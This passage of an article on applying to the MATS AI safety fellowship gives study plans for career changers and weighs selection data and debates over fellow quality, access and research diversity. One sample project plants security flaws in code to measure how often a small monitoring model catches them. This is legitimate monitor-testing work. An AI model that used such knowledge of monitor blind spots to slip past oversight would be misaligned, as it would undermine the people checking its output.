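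Applicants also need to know when they may use these tools. MATS bans AI-written applications, and the selection analysis found that streams implicitly penalised text that a detector attributed to AI. On the research-taste test, the 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as high on average as the top band, yet streams ranked only three of them. Nanda, by contrast, recommended AI tools for both the writing and the code in his task, but said he would reject write-ups that read like careless machine output.

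### A plan for a software engineer

An engineer with five years of Python, a full-time job and no machine learning experience might want to join an AI control stream. Those streams favoured software engineering in summer 2026, so she lacks only machine learning and research experience. At 12 hours a week, she could spend six weeks on ARENA's fundamentals and its transformer chapter, then three weeks on evaluations and control. She can leave reinforcement learning until she needs it for a project.

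An applicant should stop studying when she can change an exercise in a way the instructions don't cover, predict roughly what will happen, and explain the result. If she can't do this after 200 hours, she should start a project anyway.

After two or three weekend projects, she picks one to work on for six weeks. She might take 200 short programs, plant a security flaw in half of them, and measure how many flaws a small model catches when it acts as a monitor. She also has to count how often it flags clean programs, since a monitor that flags everything catches every flaw. Suppose it catches 60 of the 100 flaws. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so if a new prompt raises the figure to 65, she needs to test more programs before she can call it an improvement.

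She publishes the code and a short write-up, including what didn't work, and applies to a programme like SPAR to find a supervisor. Shortly before the coding assessment, she does a few timed exercises without AI tools. She can apply to MATS before the project is perfect, because the general application takes only a few hours.

### A plan for a maths graduate

A graduate who wants to work with ARC may be comfortable with proofs and probability but have never trained a neural network. Such a graduate would begin with a course in high-dimensional probability, which deals with large numbers of random variables at once, and write out full solutions to the exercises. If she preferred the theory of learning agents, she would use Kosoy's lectures instead. She would stop after doing two problem sets in a row without help or after eight weeks, whichever came first.

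Her project can start from the formula for a single neuron's average output. She could ask how large the error is when she applies it in a deeper network as though every input were still normal. The simplest case is a chain of two neurons, each with a weight of 1 and an output of zero for negative inputs. The first receives a standard normal input, and its output is never negative, so the second passes it on unchanged. The true average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The approximation treats the first neuron's output as normal with that mean and its actual standard deviation, about 0.58. Replacing the negative values of that normal variable with zero gives an average of about 0.48, which is roughly 20% too high.

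She can then let the second layer combine many independent neurons of similar size, prove a bound on how quickly the error shrinks as their number grows, and look for correlated neurons for which the error doesn't shrink at all. Most of the tools are in textbooks, so the result won't be a major discovery, but it gives a mentor a precise question, a proof and perhaps a counterexample to read. She can check the bound with a short PyTorch simulation. If she later applies to a stream that mixes theory with experiments, she can start ARENA then.

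## Whether the requirements narrow who enters the field

Both plans take months of unpaid evenings and train people to fit the streams' requirements. Critics worry that MATS ends up with good engineers who don't understand the risk they are meant to reduce. They also worry that people without money or contacts never get in, and that applicants all train for the same kind of research.

There are good practical reasons for strict lists. MATS (2026) expects fellows to write a research plan, carry it out and present a poster within a 12-week programme, which leaves little time to learn the basics. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in the field. A clear list also saves people from making hopeless applications, which matters most for the coding assessments, work tests and interviews.

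About 75% of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months, and according to MATS this extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. Most fellows who arrive with a gap therefore have time to fill it, which weakens the argument that the programme is too short for them to catch up. But MATS awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the first 12 weeks' work, so a fellow who starts slowly could miss out on the extension.

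### Machine-learning skill and understanding of AI risk

The sharpest dispute about MATS's selection took place in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post in which Kidd argued that the field should give more status to people who start organisations. Kidd said that MATS's bar had risen with every programme. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the median fellow had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a programme.

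Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently improved. Habryka didn't think a falling acceptance rate showed anything good. He worried that a prestigious programme attracts people who learn to look like the kind of applicant it accepts, which would also lower its acceptance rate. He guessed that ratings had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who were looking for "basically just ML skill".

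Kidd accepted most of that description. He said that more and more mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this "a feature, not a bug". He rejected the claim about half the fellows, though only from personal experience. He agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier. MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows engaged with them.

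Kidd and Habryka disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Kidd pointed out that the technical mentors Habryka most admires also seem to put research ability first and to think that strategy can be learned on the job. Habryka agreed that it often can, but he doubted that a programme should recruit people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk, because they will follow pay and prestige. Their main disagreement is therefore about motivation, which a stream's technical requirements hardly address.

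Career outcomes are the obvious test of motivation. Kidd estimates that about 2% of alumni work on making AI more capable at the leading companies, which suggests that few fellows were using MATS as a route to those jobs. He estimates that another 22% work in safety roles at for-profit companies. Habryka wouldn't find that reassuring, since he thinks safety researchers at the leading companies have felt pressure to understate the danger. Someone who thinks those roles reduce risk would count the same figures as a success.

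Mentors' ratings don't settle the argument about quality. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* averages four ratings for each fellow: skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

| Programme | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
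| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Only the first three of these programmes had finished when Kidd and Habryka were arguing, and the ratings for those three show no steady rise or fall. The ratings for Winter 2026 were somewhat better. The ratings can't show whether fellows understand AI risk less than earlier fellows did. The four ratings are so closely correlated that MATS treats them as one overall impression, and a mentor who wants fast experiments will base that impression mostly on how quickly a fellow runs them.

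Simon Lermen, who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025, guesses in the same thread that quality fell slightly between the two. He remembers the 2023 cohort as having more people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. This is one person's memory of two cohorts, but if he is right, MATS has become better at screening out weak applicants and worse at finding exceptional ones. That could be a net loss in a field where a few researchers may account for most of the progress, and an average rating of fellows would barely show it. Lermen also says that some 2025 fellows had apparently never thought much about existential risk, though he believes most were very concerned about it.

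The requirements may not have caused the change. Another commenter suggests that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS. Once those people had been through the programme, people like them would make up a smaller share of the later, larger cohorts, whatever the mentors asked for.

Lermen wants MATS to measure something beyond academic record, coding and machine-learning experience. He suggests a test without internet access, with questions such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning might come to seek power.

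MATS already had a crude measure of this kind in summer 2026, when it asked applicants to put AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS reports that streams ranked 3.8% of the applicants whose theory-of-change scores were in the lowest fifth and 15.1% of those in the highest fifth. These percentages imply that about 40 of the 188 or so people on a ranked list came from the lowest two fifths, so a low score made being ranked less likely but did not rule it out.

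The figures don't really support the commentary's claim that most of the effect comes from filtering before applicants reach the streams. The AUC is 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among Empirical applicants who reached stream review, and the margins of error overlap. Even mentors who say little about AI risk in their lists tended to choose people whose view of it resembled MATS's. They may not have been looking for that view, since anyone with research experience in AI safety has probably absorbed it.

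It is also unclear what a high score shows about an applicant. Suppose the reference ordering puts loss of control over AI first. An applicant who has thought about the subject for years and concluded that a small group seizing power with AI's help is the greater danger would lose points, while someone who mainly wants a well-paid job could read a few introductory posts the evening before and match the reference exactly. Committed people usually know the standard view, so the score measures some commitment, but it also measures agreement with MATS. If MATS gives the score more weight, more applicants will learn the expected answer.

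A memo by Chris Ackerman, which MATS cites, argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to AI safety. If MATS does that, it would do better to have applicants defend how they rank priorities and grade the argument. Lermen's test is an improvement because it requires reasons, but his sample questions assume the danger is real and leave a sceptic little room to answer well. The description of the Empirical track already sets a fairer standard, which is that fellows should be able to say why a line of work "meaningfully reduces frontier risk". An applicant can do that for a particular project without sharing anyone's list of priorities. The composite score for summer 2026 gave no separate weight to this ability.

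One MATS mentor in the thread doubts that concern about existential risk is the right thing to select for. This mentor would prefer people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, and found most projects at a recent MATS poster session "shallow". Habryka then softened his position, saying he had been thinking of people he would hire at Lightcone and feels much less strongly about the field as a whole.

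### Money, contacts and credentials

A finished first-author project is much easier to produce with a supervisor, savings or a job that leaves time for research. Applicants usually need to have worked with someone in AI safety before that person can be their referee. ARC's comparison with a top-20 university will be more familiar to people who went to one.

The referee data show how this could work against career changers. According to MATS, streams in summer 2026 ranked 4.4% of applicants who had a referee from an industry other than AI and 9.2% of those who didn't. An engineer who has spent ten years at a bank will naturally name a manager there. As with safety referees, differences in research experience may explain much of the gap. But even if the engineer is very good, a bank manager can't tell mentors much about the engineer's research ability.

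In its call for autumn 2026, MATS says it "explicitly looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook" and invites technical researchers who have never done machine learning. Past fellows on the Empirical track, which gives little weight to education and seniority, range from undergraduates to senior industry researchers. MATS also tells people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. But its guide for summer 2026 describes the ideal technical applicant as someone with research experience "generally at a postgraduate level". A self-taught engineer is welcome to apply, but will compete against people who have spent years doing research.

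Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best people rather than the people it could help most. He argues that fellows who are nearly ready will soon be able to mentor others, and that many already do so in part-time programmes such as SPAR. MATS also gives other programmes the names of at least 100 mentors who were good enough but didn't get a place. If this works, choosing strong applicants now creates more openings for everyone later. But it does little for an applicant who needs help this year, and it makes fair access to the field depend on programmes with fewer resources than MATS.

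Haimes, who lives in Colorado and can't easily leave, pressed Kidd on location. Kidd thinks anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job should move to the San Francisco Bay Area, though he concedes that not everyone can afford to. MATS largely removes this barrier for fellows by paying for housing and travel, and it lets some exceptional candidates take part remotely. Applicants face the greater expense before admission, when they have to build up a record without a stipend.

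Work samples help keep the field open because they let mentors judge what an applicant can do now. Nanda's 12-hour task and the research-taste test both gave people with modest CVs a chance. A parent with a full-time job will still have more trouble finding 12 free hours than a student will, but that is a much smaller obstacle than a year of unpaid research.

Little public data shows who gets left out. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers the education of applicants, not of the fellows chosen from them. Its table shows applicants becoming more credentialed between summer 2024 and winter 2026. The share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%, although the commentary says it has grown, and the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%. The table lists only 8% with doctorates for summer 2026, but that drop is probably an error or a change in the form,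 because the categories for that round add up to just 75%. The analysis doesn't cover family income, university or country, though MATS says elsewhere that about half of its fellows are international.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares the rates at which men and women met mentors' standards in four rounds. Women did slightly better than men in two rounds and slightly worse in the other two, including summer 2026, when the rates were 7.0% for women and 8.3% for men. Over all four rounds, the rates were nearly the same, at 7.8% for women and 8.2% for men. Women's share of applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% to 31% over those rounds. Most of the imbalance therefore exists before anyone at MATS reads an application. The lists of requirements could contribute to it by discouraging people from applying, but data on applicants can't show whether they do.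 The figures for race are too incomplete to interpret.

Some people hesitate to apply. In the thread under Kidd's post, an applicant with no doctorate, technical skills or background in AI describes looking for a mentor who would let them think and write about intelligence until a thesis emerged. Most mentors seemed to want to test specific hypotheses, and the applicant was unsure about applying.

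### The range of research

Applicants have some reason to train for the Empirical track whatever their interests. In summer 2026, 6.4% of applicants who ticked Empirical received offers, compared with 3.7% of the 520 who didn't (calculated by subtraction from the totals in MATS's funnel). Of the 36 people who ticked Theory and received offers, at least 17 had also ticked Empirical.

This isn't a reason for a mathematician to retrain as an engineer. The people who ticked Empirical may have been stronger applicants. Among applicants who reached stream review, streams ranked 33% of those who ticked Theory and 23% of those who ticked Empirical. The groups overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it gives theorists no reason to think mentors are less interested in them. A mathematician who spends a year on engineering to join the larger track also gives up a year of the mathematics that would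 have made her unusual.

What mentors require of applicants affects the range of research less than which mentors MATS chooses. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to be mentors for summer 2026 and that MATS rejected about 80% of them. Thirty expert advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. It filled the remaining places, about half the total, from the people in between, using ratings from past fellows and staff and a list of promising research agendas that it thought deserved a boost. A prospective mentor with an unusual agenda can therefore still be chosen, but only if the advisers didn't rank them in the bottom 40%.

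Kidd originally modelled this panel on the experts who advised Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, on its grants. He says MATS has for at least two and a half years made these choices without consulting the funder. Even so, a panel of established experts will tend to favour research that established experts already respect, and Kidd admits that choosing the panel introduces some bias.

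One commenter on his post went much further, accusing MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems in favour of others working on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that both do important research, and that the panel and feedback from past fellows had informed a difficult decision. The commenter later called the original comment low-effort and praised how well MATS is run, but still thought MATS should defend its research priorities itself rather than defer to a committee. That is a fair demand, because the panel's approval shows that a line of research has support among experts, and the critics think most of those experts are wrong.

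Kidd doesn't dispute that MATS has moved from theoretical towards empirical research. He says it mostly produces "Iterators", who are good at running experiments, and that the share of "Connectors", who link theory to experiments, has probably fallen. He thinks the number of Connectors has still grown, because the programme is larger and MATS considers research diversity when it chooses mentors. He also expects AI to take over more of the Iterators' work, which could lead mentors to value strategic knowledge again. That would put applicants who have trained only to implement other people's ideas at a disadvantage.

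Fellows' own incentives also narrow the research. The mentor who found the posters shallow points out that a finished project helps a fellow's career more than time spent thinking does, even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking. This mentor had started choosing people who would be happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce something.

MATS has since widened its range in other directions, adding a Biosecurity track and a Founding and Field-Building track for autumn 2026. The second is open to founders and operators who have never done research. It follows from Kidd's argument the year before that the field neglects such people. The first fellows in both tracks finished on 4 December 2026, too recently to know how they will do. The new tracks bring in people whom a coding test would have kept out, but they don't answer the complaint about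 theory. Answering that would take more mentors who do theoretical work.
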